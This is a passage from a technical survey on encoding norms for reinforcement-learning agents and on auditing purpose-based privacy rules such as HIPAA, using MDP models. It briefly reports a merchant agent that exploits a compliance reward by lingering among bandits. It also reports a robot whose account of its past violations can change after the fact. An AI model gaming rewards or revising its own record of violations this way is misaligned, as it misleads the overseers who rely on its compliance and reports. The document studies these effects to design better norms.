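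Resetting the automaton after a violation can undercount violations when duties overlap. If the clerk opens one record, opens another a step later and never reports either, she misses two deadlines. The automaton counts only the first missed deadline, because it then resets and no longer tracks the second access. An auditor who needs an exact count can run a separate automaton for each access.

The reset is part of a technique called the normative restraining bolt. The original restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards a learning program for satisfying temporal formulas. Neufeld and colleagues found that this can backfire when a norm is conditional, because the norm is also satisfied whenever its condition is false. For example, if the merchant must not cut wood, the program receives the compliance reward at every step where there is no tree to cut.

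In one small case, the merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for selling it, with a discount factor of 0.9. To make the merchant give up the wood, the compliance reward has to exceed 103.14 points per step. But with any reward above 59.99, the merchant does better by lingering in an area full of bandits, where it makes 15 futile attempts to escape and collects the reward for each. So no reward makes the merchant both obey the rule and go to market. The normative version penalises violations instead, so steps at which the norm doesn't apply earn nothing.

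Compliance statistics can have the same flaw. If a hospital counts every day without a late report as a success, a department can improve its score by adding days on which nobody opens a record. The number of late reports per access is a better measure.

### Exceptions

LTL can express the traffic rule about red lights, including its exception for safe right turns:

$$\Box\big((\text{red} \land \neg(\text{right turn} \land \text{safe})) \rightarrow \neg\text{proceed}\big)$$

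However, the permission is now only part of the prohibition's condition, so every new exception means rewriting the formula, as does every exception to an exception, such as a ban on right turns at red lights near schools. After a few rewrites, the formula becomes hard to check against the statute.

Defeasible deontic logic, which Neufeld's normative supervisor uses, keeps the rules separate. A strict rule always holds, a defeasible rule holds unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a defeater can only block the conclusion of a defeasible rule. The ban on proceeding becomes a defeasible rule and the permission to turn right becomes a defeater, so a change in the law means adding or removing a rule. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the supervisor is slow, because its theorem prover has to run whenever the program in training enters a new state, and that it does not account for temporal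 norms. Restraining bolts avoid the delay by looking up each move of the automaton in a table.

Restraining bolts handle an exception with a bonus that cancels the penalty. Neufeld and colleagues gave the merchant a penalty of 100 for cutting wood and a bonus of 100 for cutting wood when it had none. The trained program cut wood exactly once. The bonus has to match the penalty. If someone raises the penalty to 150 but leaves the bonus at 100, the permitted act carries a net penalty of 50.

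An agent can apply an exception to a norm only if it can recognise when the exception holds. Neufeld tested this in a larger Pac-Man maze with a blue and an orange ghost, where the norms forbade eating either one until a new rule permitted eating the blue one. The program had learned from 300 games with penalties for violations, and it summarised each situation by a few features, including the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. Over 1,000 test games it rarely used the permission, eating 0.018 blue ghosts per game. When Neufeld split the ghost count by colour, the program ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Auditors similarly can't tell whether a right turn fell under the exception if the log doesn't record whether the road was clear.

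People may also disagree about which exceptions apply. In π-NoCCHIO, the system in Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, an adviser models each stakeholder as a set of arguments for and against applying a norm. In one example, a self-driving taxi stops on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's model includes the argument that taxis may stop for customers. The police model includes the counterargument that this exception doesn't apply if there is parking nearby, in this case a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces.

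The adviser accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this with the rest. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the adviser accepts it and rejects the taxi exception. The prohibition then stands, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other, the adviser uses a ranking of the stakeholders to decide between them.

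The taxi compares its options by violations first, and by reward only when violations are equal. In Alcaraz's illustration, stopping on the road has a reward of 100 but carries one violation, and driving to the parking space at 70 km/h has a reward of 80 but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h has a reward of 60 and at 30 km/h a reward of 40, both without a violation, so the taxi drives there at 50 km/h.

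After training, the operator can remove the stakeholder models, which keeps the company's reasoning confidential, and reconnect them after an accident. Investigators can then reconstruct which norms applied and which argument defeated an exception. This explains the verdict, but gives only indirect evidence of why the trained program chose the act.

### Obligations that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because someone has violated another norm. For example, a hospital may forbid physicians to disclose a record without authorisation and require anyone who does so to notify the patient at the next step. The obvious translation into LTL is

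$$\Box\,\neg\text{disclose} \;\land\; \Box(\text{disclose} \rightarrow \bigcirc\,\text{notify})$$

The second half of this formula has no effect, because a trace without disclosures satisfies it automatically and a trace with a disclosure fails the first half. A physician who notifies the patient of a disclosure therefore gets the same verdict as one who hides it.

The 2022 version of the normative supervisor has trouble with a related case. Suppose a nurse ought to phone a patient or, failing that, leave a message, but could also do nothing. Because she can take only one action at a time, the supervisor treats the obligation to phone as strictly prohibiting the other two actions. As Neufeld concedes, the program receives the same punishment for leaving a message as for doing nothing.

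The remedy is to give each norm its own penalty. Neufeld and colleagues told the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, if bandits attacked it there, to surrender its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). The game forced the merchant to pass through one dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it surrendered its goods there and then avoided a second dangerous area, although this meant collecting fewer resources. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area, because the first violation had already made the penalty unavoidable.

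These results consist of one route for each set of norms, and the researchers found the penalties by trial and error. The results show that the technique can produce the right behaviour, but not how often it does.

Separate penalties correctly make it worse to violate both the original norm and the contrary-to-duty obligation than to violate the original norm alone. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) observe in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that this holds for any positive weights. If the penalty is 10 for the disclosure and 4 for the failure to notify, the physician who notifies the patient has a total of 10 and the one who doesn't has 14. But when more norms interact, the result depends on the weights.

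### When every action violates something

Sometimes no action complies with every norm. LTL is of little help here, because the usual method selects the strategy with the highest probability of satisfying all the formulas together. If the formulas can't all be true, this probability is zero for every strategy, so the method can't distinguish a minor breach from a serious one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the agent decide at each step, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended norm stays in its current state, as if the step hadn't happened, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent looks for the strategy with the lowest total discounted penalty.

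They tried this on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room home, with a discount factor of 0.99. The weights were 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people.

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost of its choice | Cost of an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but soon evaporates | Waits | 2.97 | 200 for vacuuming it |
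| Broken glass, with no way to warn the resident | Vacuums the glass and damages itself | 200 | At least 5,001 for leaving it for one step |
| Broken glass, with the resident probably on the phone | Interrupts the call to warn her and leaves the glass | 103.96 | 200 for vacuuming it |

In a fourth scenario, the robot's only norm was to keep the rooms clean, which was impossible because the resident kept making messes and the battery ran down. The robot vacuumed for as long as it could and then recharged.

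The choices look sensible, but the researchers set the weights by hand and didn't compare the method with any other. The result in the third row also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With a factor of 0.995 it would be 200, raising the total penalty for warning the resident to about 204, so the robot would damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

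At each step, the robot recalculates which norms to count as suspended in the past, choosing the interpretation of its history with the lowest penalty. Its account of which norm it broke, and when, can therefore change later, so an auditor should establish violations from the log and the written norms instead.

The normative supervisor also handles conflicts by recommending a "lesser evil" when no action complies (Neufeld, 2023, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). But by then it may be too late to avoid the conflict. In the larger Pac-Man maze, for example, the player can get trapped between two edible ghosts and have to eat one, although the norms forbid it.

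| Program in the larger maze | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 0.823 | 0.846 | 90.8% |
| Supervisor during play only | 0.002 | 0.041 | 91.1% |
| Penalties during training only | 0.019 | 0.015 | 91.9% |
| Both | 0.000 | 0.021 | 90.4% |

Penalties alone led to slightly fewer violations than the supervisor alone, 0.034 per game compared with 0.043. Neufeld attributes this to the traps, which a program can learn to avoid during training, whereas the supervisor reacts only once the player is caught.

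How the agent got into the conflict can affect the blame. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. If the duty to save the child takes priority, the supervisor treats the speeding as compliant, which seems right. But it would do the same if the driver's own carelessness had caused the emergency. An auditor can use the combined model to check whether the auditee could have avoided the conflict by acting differently earlier. If so, the earlier choice may be the violation to record.

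Whether norms conflict may depend on facts the agent doesn't know. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe a self-driving car that must move right when an emergency vehicle approaches, with a weight of 1, but must not move right if a cyclist is there, with a weight of 2. The car can't tell whether there is a cyclist. Staying put is certain to violate the norm of weight 1, and moving right would, in the worst case, violate the norm of weight 2, so the car does best to stay. If there turns out to have been no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm.

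An auditor with camera footage might therefore fault a decision that was correct given the information the car had. Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest wording such norms in terms of what the agent believes, for instance "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". They prove that, if all the norms depend only on the agent's beliefs and choices and its beliefs are accurate, the best decision is the same from the car's and the auditor's points of view. The beliefs can be incomplete, as they are here. They have not yet tested this part of their work in experiments.

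### Ten small breaches and one grave one

One objection to adding up all of these penalties is that enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. Suppose a late report has a penalty of 1 and an unauthorised disclosure has a penalty of 10. An agent that minimises the total would then disclose a record to avoid eleven late reports. With the weights of the robot vacuum cleaner, damage to 200 robots counts as much as an injury to one person. A larger weight on the serious violation only raises the number of minor ones needed to outweigh it.

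Some modellers want many light violations to be able to outweigh a serious one. Alcaraz notes that weights allow this, and offers a ranking of the norms for those who would rather protect the most important ones. For a hospital, a hundred late reports may well indicate a worse problem than one disclosure, but probably no number of late reports could justify a deliberate disclosure.

*Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2018) orders violations by severity instead of adding up penalties, so it needs no exchange rate between them. A simple way to apply such an ordering is to count the violations at each level and compare the counts, starting with the most severe level. If disclosures are more severe than late reports, a record with one disclosure and no late reports is worse than one with no disclosures and a thousand late reports. The number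 of late reports matters only when two records have the same number of disclosures.

An ordering is harder to apply when violations are uncertain. If the agent compares expected numbers of violations, it will accept a thousand certain late reports to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a disclosure. Ranking the norms strictly above the task has a similar effect. When Neufeld tried this in the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position for the whole game, because he ran no risk of eating a ghost there.

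Alcaraz proposes softening the ranking with a tolerance. In his example, three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20, respectively. A strict ranking picks the first. A tolerance of 0.3 would let the agent choose the second but not the third. However, someone has to choose the tolerance, and it again lets the agent trade violations for reward.

For a finished log, weights can reproduce the ordering if the number of minor violations has a limit. If a clerk can be late with at most 20 reports a year, a weight of 21 for a disclosure and 1 for a late report ensures that one disclosure outweighs all the late reports. The same weights fail when the auditor evaluates a strategy, because a 1 per cent chance of a disclosure adds only 0.21 to the expected penalty, less than a single late report. An auditor can judge a finished log by listing the violations by severity,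 but judging a strategy also requires knowing how much risk of a grave violation the hospital would accept to prevent a minor one, and few written rules contain that figure.

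## Rules about the purpose of an action

An auditor can check all the norms so far against what the auditee did and when, but other rules also depend on why the auditee did it. HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of health information, lets a hospital use a patient's record without the patient's authorisation only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. A physician who opens a record to gossip violates this rule, even though the access looks the same as one made to treat the patient.

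Tschantz and colleagues distinguish exclusivity rules from prohibitive rules. An exclusivity rule, like HIPAA's, allows something only for listed purposes. A prohibitive rule forbids something for a named purpose but allows it for any other, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of its customers' emails for marketing. If an auditor proves that an action was for the named purpose, the auditee has therefore complied with an exclusivity rule but violated a prohibitive one. A prohibitive rule doesn't require anyone to work against the named purpose. If a hospital forbids referrals for profit, a physician may still earn money from a referral, as long as he ignored the money when deciding to make it.

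One earlier software method for enforcing such rules, by Byun and colleagues, labels records and staff roles with purposes and grants access when the labels match. But a physician whose role is labelled "treatment" can then open a neighbour's record out of curiosity. Other methods list the sequences of actions that count as serving each purpose. Somebody has to choose these labels or lists by intuition, and Tschantz and colleagues wanted to derive them from a model instead.

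### The argument from planning

Their argument has four premises:

1. A reward function can score a purpose. For a purpose $p$, the number $r^p(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ in state $s$ serves $p$, and the expected total discounted reward measures how well a strategy serves it over time.
2. A person acts for a purpose if he chooses the action while planning to achieve that purpose.
3. Planning for $p$ alone means adopting an optimal strategy for the MDP with reward function $r^p$.
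4. Someone who plans for $p$ alone takes no steps that contribute nothing to it.

It follows that an act is for $p$ only if it belongs to an optimal strategy for $p$ without redundant steps.

The first premise uses a score instead of a goal because people can achieve many purposes to a greater or lesser degree. Marketing, for example, is never finished. But someone has to choose the numbers. In the hospital model, only a diagnosis counts toward the score, although treatment also involves pain, risk and expense.

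The second premise comes from philosophy. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) cites Richard Taylor, who distinguished the purpose of an action (what the person wanted to result) from its effects (what actually results).

The third premise is the most doubtful. A physician who sincerely tries to help a patient but picks the second-best test is acting for treatment in the ordinary sense, even though his act isn't part of any optimal strategy. Tschantz and colleagues concede that optimality is an unrealistically high standard for people.

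### Redundant steps and the Stop action

The fourth premise needs a definition of a step that contributes nothing. An act can be for a purpose without being necessary for it, so requiring necessity would be too strict. Suppose a physician can reach a diagnosis either by sending the record to a specialist or by ordering an MRI scan. Neither act is necessary, because he could do the other, but whichever he chooses is for the diagnosis.

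Tschantz and colleagues therefore borrow a weaker condition from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's work on causes. An action in a sequence is redundant if the rest of the sequence, unchanged, would serve the purpose just as well without it. If the physician sends the record and orders no scan, he would have no diagnosis without sending the record, so sending it is not redundant.

To apply this idea to an MDP, they add an action called Stop to every state. It earns nothing and leaves the state as it is:

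$$r(s,\text{Stop}) = 0, \qquad t(s \mid s,\text{Stop}) = 1$$

A strategy always prescribes the same action in the same state, so an agent who stops never starts again. A strategy is redundant if another optimal strategy takes the same actions until it stops, but sometimes stops earlier and never later, however chance events turn out. An MDP is non-redundant if its optimal strategies exclude these surplus actions.

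Comparing whole strategies in this way would be laborious, but the full version of the paper proves a simpler test. An optimal strategy $\sigma$ is non-redundant if and only if

$$Q^*(s,\sigma(s)) > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in which } \sigma(s) \neq \text{Stop}$$

The proof also shows that a non-redundant optimal strategy always exists. In any optimal strategy, the modeller can replace each action worth zero or less with Stop, which is worth zero, without lowering the strategy's value.

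In the hospital model, only discounting rules out sending the record from s2, where the X-ray is already clear, because sending delays the diagnosis. Without discounting, sending the record and diagnosing immediately would both be worth 12, and the redundancy test would not distinguish between them because both values are above zero.

Sending the record from s6, after the diagnosis, does not delay any later reward, so its value is 0, the same as stopping. In an ordinary MDP, sending the record therefore counts as one of the best actions for treatment, even though the treatment is over. The redundancy test excludes it because its value is not above zero. The table compares three strategies that differ only in s2 and s6, again with a discount factor of 0.9.

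| Action at s2 | Action at s6 | Treatment value at s1 | Optimal? | Non-redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Stop | 10.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Send | Stop | 9.53 | No | Not applicable |
| Diagnose | Send | 10.50 | Yes | No |

Only the first strategy can be for treatment. The third matters in practice because looking at a record out of curiosity often doesn't make the patient's treatment any worse.

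The formal test is narrower than the informal idea, since it only removes surplus actions at the end. Suppose the physician has to wait one step for a lab result and can either do nothing during that step or read a celebrity's record. Both lead to the same diagnosis at the same time, so both are optimal and have a value above zero. Stop can't replace the reading, because stopping is permanent and would forfeit the diagnosis. The reading therefore passes the test, although it contributes nothing. The auditor can fix this by giving every access to a record a small negative reward, so that an access is optimal only if it brings some benefit.

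### Hard cases

A physician who sends the record from s4, where the X-ray is not enough, fails to get a diagnosis one time in five. Even when he fails, on the planning account he sent the record for the purpose of treatment, because sending was worth 8.64 when he chose it and stopping was worth 0. This seems right, since a surgeon whose patient dies on the operating table was still operating to save the patient. Methods that approve only sequences of actions that achieve the purpose would count the failed referral as a violation.

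The account also allows for two equally good actions. If an MRI scan from s4 had the same 80 per cent chance of success, ordering the scan and sending the record would both be optimal, and either could be for treatment. But if the scan succeeded 81 per cent of the time, it would be worth 8.75, and sending the record would no longer be optimal. A physician who sent the record would then breach an exclusivity rule because of a one-percentage-point difference that neither he nor the auditor is likely to know about. An auditor would do better to treat such a narrow gap as a tie.

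Whether an action is for treatment depends on what the physician could expect when he decided, not on whether it happened to help. Suppose the outside test improves on a clear X-ray for one patient in twenty, raising the quality of the diagnosis from 12 to 15. The average quality after sending is then 12.15, which is worth $0.9 \times 12.15 \approx 10.94$ from s2, less than the 12 for diagnosing immediately. Sending the record from s2 is therefore not for treatment, even for the patient who benefits.

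The discount factor can change the verdict here, whereas in the original model any factor below 1 gave the same answer. If the outside test always raised the quality to 13, sending from s2 would be worth 11.7 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 12.87 with a factor of 0.99, and only the second figure exceeds 12. An auditor who allows for second opinions therefore has to decide how much a delay harms the patient.

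Actions with more than one purpose are the hardest for this account, because the best compromise between two purposes may not be the best plan for either. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) acknowledge in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that most auditees pursue several purposes at once, and that a single plan can contain actions for different purposes.

For example, a hospital might allow physicians to use records both for treatment and for controlling costs. From s4, a scan has a treatment value of 9.72 and costs 5, sending the record has a treatment value of 8.64 and costs 1, and stopping has no value and no cost. Sending is the best choice overall, with a net value of 7.64 compared with 4.72 for the scan. But the scan is best for treatment and stopping is cheapest, so an auditor who checked each purpose separately would conclude that the physician had sent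 the record for neither. A combined reward function avoids this mistake, but the auditor then needs to know how the hospital weighs treatment against cost.

Mixed motives cause the opposite error under a prohibitive rule. Tschantz and colleagues say that an auditor can clear someone of acting for profit if his behaviour fits no non-redundant optimal strategy for profit. In their profit model, sending the record from s2 or s4 has a reward of 9 and every other action has a reward of 0. From s2, a physician who wants both the fee and the diagnosis gets $9 + 0.9 \times 12 = 19.8$ by sending first, compared with 12 for diagnosing immediately, so he sends the record and then makes the diagnosis. Someone who cared only about profit would have stopped after sending, because the diagnosis earns no fee. The physician's behaviour therefore fits no non-redundant optimal strategy for profit, and an auditor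 using this test would clear him of acting for profit even though he sent the record partly for the fee.

Tschantz and colleagues miss this consequence when they write that the best strategy for treatment is also a non-redundant optimal strategy for profit. By their own definitions it is not, because it passes up the fee at s2 and makes an unpaid diagnosis at s5. One fix is to add a small reward for finishing the case, on the assumption that a physician who abandoned his patients would lose his job. The exclusivity rule doesn't have this problem at s2. Sending from there is not the best plan for treatment, whatever else the physician wanted, so the auditor still finds a violation.

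### What people mean by "purpose"

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their account matches ordinary usage. They compared it with the assumption, common to many earlier methods, that an act is for a purpose if it furthers that purpose. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered 50 cents per questionnaire.

Each participant read a rule that a hospital would share a patient's record with an outside specialist only to provide that patient with treatment. The participant then read four scenarios in random order. In each, a case worker made a plan that included sharing a record with a specialist. The plan's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to reduce the hospital's costs, and the specialist either succeeded in treating the patient or did not.

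The researchers received 207 completed questionnaires. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on eight simple questions about the facts of the scenarios, which left 187. The answers to whether the case worker had obeyed the rule were as follows:

| Goal of the plan | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed | Don't know | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | 97% | 1% | 2% |
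| Treatment | No | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Lower costs | Yes | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Lower costs | No | 17% | 5% | 79% |

The theories predict different answers in the two middle rows. If purpose depended on results, most people should have said that the case worker broke the rule when the treatment failed and obeyed it when the treatment succeeded, but they said the opposite. When the goal was to lower costs, success raised the share who answered "obeyed" from 17 to 24 per cent, a small but statistically significant effect.

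The agreement is weaker for the cost-cutting plans. Judging by some of the written answers, this may be because several people felt that sharing the record was for treatment, since someone who wanted to treat the patient would have done the same. On this view, a person obeys the rule if he does what someone with the right purpose would do, whatever his own plan. Tschantz and colleagues note that their audit algorithm checks for this, since an auditor can't observe plans. They could not test the idea with these data because the scenarios did not specify whether a person planning for treatment would have shared the record.

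The researchers list several other limitations. The scenarios mentioned plans explicitly, which may have primed people to think of purpose in terms of planning. The participants chose to take part and may not represent the wider public, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. No participant enforced the rule or was subject to it. The researchers also cite the Knobe effect, a finding from experimental philosophy that people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional even if the person who caused it was not aiming at it. This could matter for prohibitive rules, which usually name a purpose that people disapprove of, but the survey tested only an exclusivity rule.

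The survey also did not test the third premise, because its scenarios described what the case worker was trying to achieve but not whether sharing the record was the best way to achieve it. The answers are therefore no evidence that people would call a sincere but second-best plan a violation, though they are good evidence that people judge purpose by plans more than by results.

### Using information for a purpose

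Some purpose rules restrict the use of information rather than a visible act. For example, an advertising network may promise not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but retrieve records that contain both gender and details it is allowed to use. The log shows that the network retrieved the records, but not whether gender influenced which advertisement it chose.

*Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the planning account to such cases with a partially observable MDP. This model adds a set $O$ of possible observations and a function $\nu$, where $\nu(o \mid a,s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent doesn't know the state for certain, so it assigns a probability to each state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and follows a strategy that determines its action from them.

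In their main example, the network can show a visitor one of three advertisements, with these rewards:

| Advertisement | Female visitor | Male visitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The network believes that half of its visitors are women, and it can look up a visitor in its database before choosing an advertisement. If the database contains every visitor's gender and the discount factor is 0.9, looking up the visitor and then showing the better-suited advertisement is worth $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Showing advertisement 2 immediately is worth 7, so the best plan for marketing uses gender.

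To define compliance, Tschantz and colleagues ask what the network would do if it could not tell the genders apart. They group observations that differ only in the forbidden information and treat each group $G$ as a single observation:

$$\nu'(G \mid a,s') = \sum_{o \in G} \nu(o \mid a,s')$$

The rest of the model stays the same. A compliant agent plans with this reduced model, as if it did not know the forbidden information. In this model, looking the visitor up brings no benefit and delays the reward, so it is worth only $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$. The network's best choice is to show advertisement 2 to everyone immediately, and the rule reduces the value it can achieve by 1.1 per visitor.

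The auditor has to decide which observations to group together when some database entries leave gender blank. Under the strict reading, the auditor groups "female", "male" and blank entries. Under a looser reading, the auditor groups only "female" and "male", so the network is allowed to distinguish blank entries from the rest. The choice makes no difference if blanks are equally common for both genders. But if more than two thirds of the visitors with blank entries are women, advertisement 1 has a higher average reward than advertisement 2 for visitors with blank entries. Under the looser reading, the network may then show them advertisement 1, in effect using the blank as a clue to gender.

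If the record also lists past purchases, the network can still infer gender from them even when the gender entries are grouped. The definition restricts the use of a particular piece of information, so a rule against targeting women or men by any means would also have to group other clues to gender, such as purchases.

Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of compliance. Under the cognitive definition, the agent must choose its strategy by planning with the reduced model. Under the weaker behaviourist definition, its actions only have to match some optimal strategy for that model. An auditor who sees only actions and observations can't verify that an agent meets the cognitive definition, so Tschantz and colleagues use the behaviourist one in their audit algorithm.

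The difference matters when several strategies are equally good. Suppose advertisement 2 comes in two equally effective versions, and the network must look visitors up before showing either. It could show one version to women and the other to men. Each choice matches an optimal strategy for the reduced model, so the network satisfies the behaviourist definition even though it used gender. It fails the cognitive definition, which guarantees noninterference, a standard condition in computer security. Here noninterference means the network would act the same way if the visitor's recorded gender were different.

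Tschantz and colleagues reply that using gender in this way doesn't improve the marketing, so the network must be using it for some other purpose, which the rule doesn't forbid. This answer works for a promise about marketing, but not for a rule against using gender at all. To detect such use, an auditor can compare how the network treats many female and male visitors, since a consistent difference shows that the network is not following any single strategy for the reduced model. Another safeguard is to make the network commit to a strategy before it learns anyone's gender.

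An agent can also comply with a prohibitive rule on information by not pursuing the named purpose at all. A network that uses gender only for medical research hasn't broken a promise not to use it for marketing, although its actions would look like a violation to an auditor who assumed it was marketing. The auditor therefore has to consider what other purposes the agent might have had. In a hospital, the plausible purposes, such as treatment, billing, research and training, may be few enough to check individually. Elsewhere, the auditor may need the authority to make the agent state its purpose, and can then check whether its actions fit.

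## How an auditor builds a model of an institution

The examples so far started from a finished model, but in practice the auditor has to build one. Tschantz and colleagues concede that this is difficult and hope for methods that find violations without a complete model. Until such methods exist, the auditor has to build the model, which takes six steps.

| Step | Main sources | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
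| Fix the question | The complaint, the rule at issue | Using one standard for rules that have different aims |
| Choose roles and actions | Job descriptions, interviews, software menus | Leaving out something the auditee could have done instead |
| Choose states | Access records, case files | Merging situations that the rule treats differently |
| Estimate transitions | Outcome data | Taking rates from a different kind of case |
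| Encode the norms | Written rules, interviews, past sanctions | Losing an exception, or mistaking a habit for a rule |
| Test the model | Past cases with known verdicts | Adjusting the model until it gives the expected verdict |

### The question, the roles and the actions

The physician who refers a patient to his own practice is subject to three sets of rules. HIPAA limits the purposes for which he may transmit the record, the hospital restricts outside consultations, and the patient's insurer pays only if the referral had a medical reason. The auditor needs only one reward function, because all three sets of rules depend on whether the referral served treatment. If the insurer paid only for the cheapest adequate test, the auditor would need a second reward function that included costs.

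Tschantz and colleagues list some questions an auditor would ask about the referral. Was the test relevant to the patient's condition? Did the patient benefit from it? Was it the best option? To answer them, the auditor needs a model with states that describe the patient's condition, a reward function that measures expected benefit, and a list of the alternatives.

One person can have several roles. An auditor who lists the physician only as a member of the hospital's staff can't represent that he also owns the business that received the record.

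The list of actions is the easiest part to get wrong, because the log contains only the actions that somebody took. Leaving out a good alternative makes the auditee's conduct look better than it was.

### Reading the records of strangers

Tschantz and colleagues show how much one missing action can matter. A regional health information organisation stores medical records for the whole region, so a physician can open the records of people he has never met. The rules allow him to read records only for treatment, but reading a stranger's records might help him treat that person later. The organisation can run an audit program on simulated logs to learn when reading is justified, then use the results to write a simple procedure for physicians.

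In the simplest model, the physician can only read a record or do nothing. Reading patient $i$'s record improves that patient's treatment by $\delta_i$, and the patient seeks treatment from him with probability $p_i$. Doing nothing has no benefit, so he is always allowed to read the record with the highest $p_i \delta_i$, however unlikely that patient is to seek treatment from him.

But he could also study the medical literature, which improves his treatment of every patient by $\delta_s$. Let $h$ be his memory span, the number of steps for which reading or studying still helps him. For simplicity, the model also has $h$ patients in the system. Each of them is the next patient with probability $p$, and the next patient comes from outside the system with probability $q$. Reading one record helps with probability $p$, while studying helps if any patient comes, which has probability $hp+q$.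 Reading is therefore better when $p\,\delta_r > (hp+q)\,\delta_s$, or

$$\delta_r > \frac{hp+q}{p}\,\delta_s$$

where $\delta_r$ is the benefit of reading that record. In the experiments, this condition decided most cases. With $h=2$, $p=0.0001$ and $q=0.9698$, reading the record has to improve the patient's treatment by 9,700 times as much as studying would. Few managers would think that possible, so the organisation could forbid physicians to read a record unless they have reason to believe that the patient is much more likely than average to seek care. An appointment would be such a reason. If one patient has a 50 per cent chance of being next and the chance that anyone comes is 97 per cent, the factor falls to about 1.9.

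The researchers ran 33 versions of the model, with a memory span of 2 or 3 and discount factors from 0.01 to 0.9. The condition was too strict when the discount factor was large and the basic benefit of treatment was small. In those cases, a physician could be justified in reading a record for a smaller benefit than the condition required, even while another patient was waiting.

Each state records the last $h$ actions, so the model grows quickly:

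| Memory span | States | Time for one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,088 | 1.3 to 27 seconds |
| 3 | 16,250 | 261 seconds to 70 minutes |

Finding the threshold for one version took 10 to 12 audits, so the slowest version could have taken about 14 hours on the researchers' small laptop. A memory span of 4 would need 287,712 states by their formula, $(h+2)^{h+3}+(h+2)^{h+1}$. A real physician remembers far more than four things, so the model is useful for finding a general rule but not for judging a particular physician's month.

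The factor of 9,700 also depends on the list of actions. If the physician could do more good by phoning patients with overdue test results, the threshold would rise again.

### States that separate right from wrong

The states must be detailed enough to always distinguish a compliant act from a violation. Suppose the auditor of the hospital referral has the access records but not the X-ray findings, so merges s2 (the X-ray is clear) and s4 (it is not) into one state, "X-ray taken". In this state, an immediate diagnosis succeeds nine times in ten, so it is worth $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$. Sending the record first raises the chance of a diagnosis to 98 per cent but delays it by a step.

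With a discount factor of 0.9, sending is worth $0.9 \times 0.98 \times 12 \approx 10.58$, so every referral looks like a violation, even those that patients needed. Raising the factor to 0.95 makes sending worth 11.17, and every referral then looks justified. The full model gave the same verdict for every discount factor below 1. An auditor can catch this error by taking two cases that the rule treats differently and checking whether the model puts them in different states.

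Tschantz and colleagues advise against using one state with two actions, "send when the X-ray is clear" and "send when it is not", because mixing the situation with the act can introduce errors.

In their model of the advertising network, Tschantz and colleagues define each state by the visitor's gender, the gender recorded in the database, and the advertisement the visitor has seen. With two genders, three possible database entries (female, male or blank) and four possibilities for the advertisement (one of three, or none), this gives 24 states. Separating actual from recorded gender lets the model represent blank or mistaken entries. Adding five age groups would raise the number of states to 120, and the auditor would have to estimate how well each advertisement works for each group.

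### Probabilities and rewards

Transition probabilities come from outcome data, which are often scarce. If the physician's practice has tested 50 X-rays and succeeded with 40, the best estimate of the success rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 91 per cent. The cases may also be unrepresentative. If physicians send only the most difficult X-rays for testing, the success rate for an ordinary unclear X-ray is probably higher. The figures may also be biased, because they come from a business that belongs to the auditee.

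Before collecting more data, the auditor should find out which numbers affect the verdict. In the hospital model, neither the 0.9 chance of a clear X-ray nor the 0.8 success rate affects it, as long as the test has some chance of success. The verdict depends on whether the X-ray was clear and whether a second opinion has any value, so the auditor should investigate those. The success rate would matter if the physician could instead have ordered an MRI scan with a success rate of 81 per cent. The auditor would then need about 25,000 cases of each test to reliably distinguish 81 per cent from 80.

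The data should also be no newer than the decision. If a study published in June shows that the test rarely works, it is not evidence against a referral made in March.

The auditor also needs a source for the rewards. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the reward of 9 for a well-targeted advertisement could stand for its click-through rate or its average rating in market research. These two measures can rank advertisements differently, since people also click on things they dislike. If the network planned its campaign by click-through rates, the auditor should use them too, because the auditor is trying to reconstruct the network's planning.

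### Grounding and adherence

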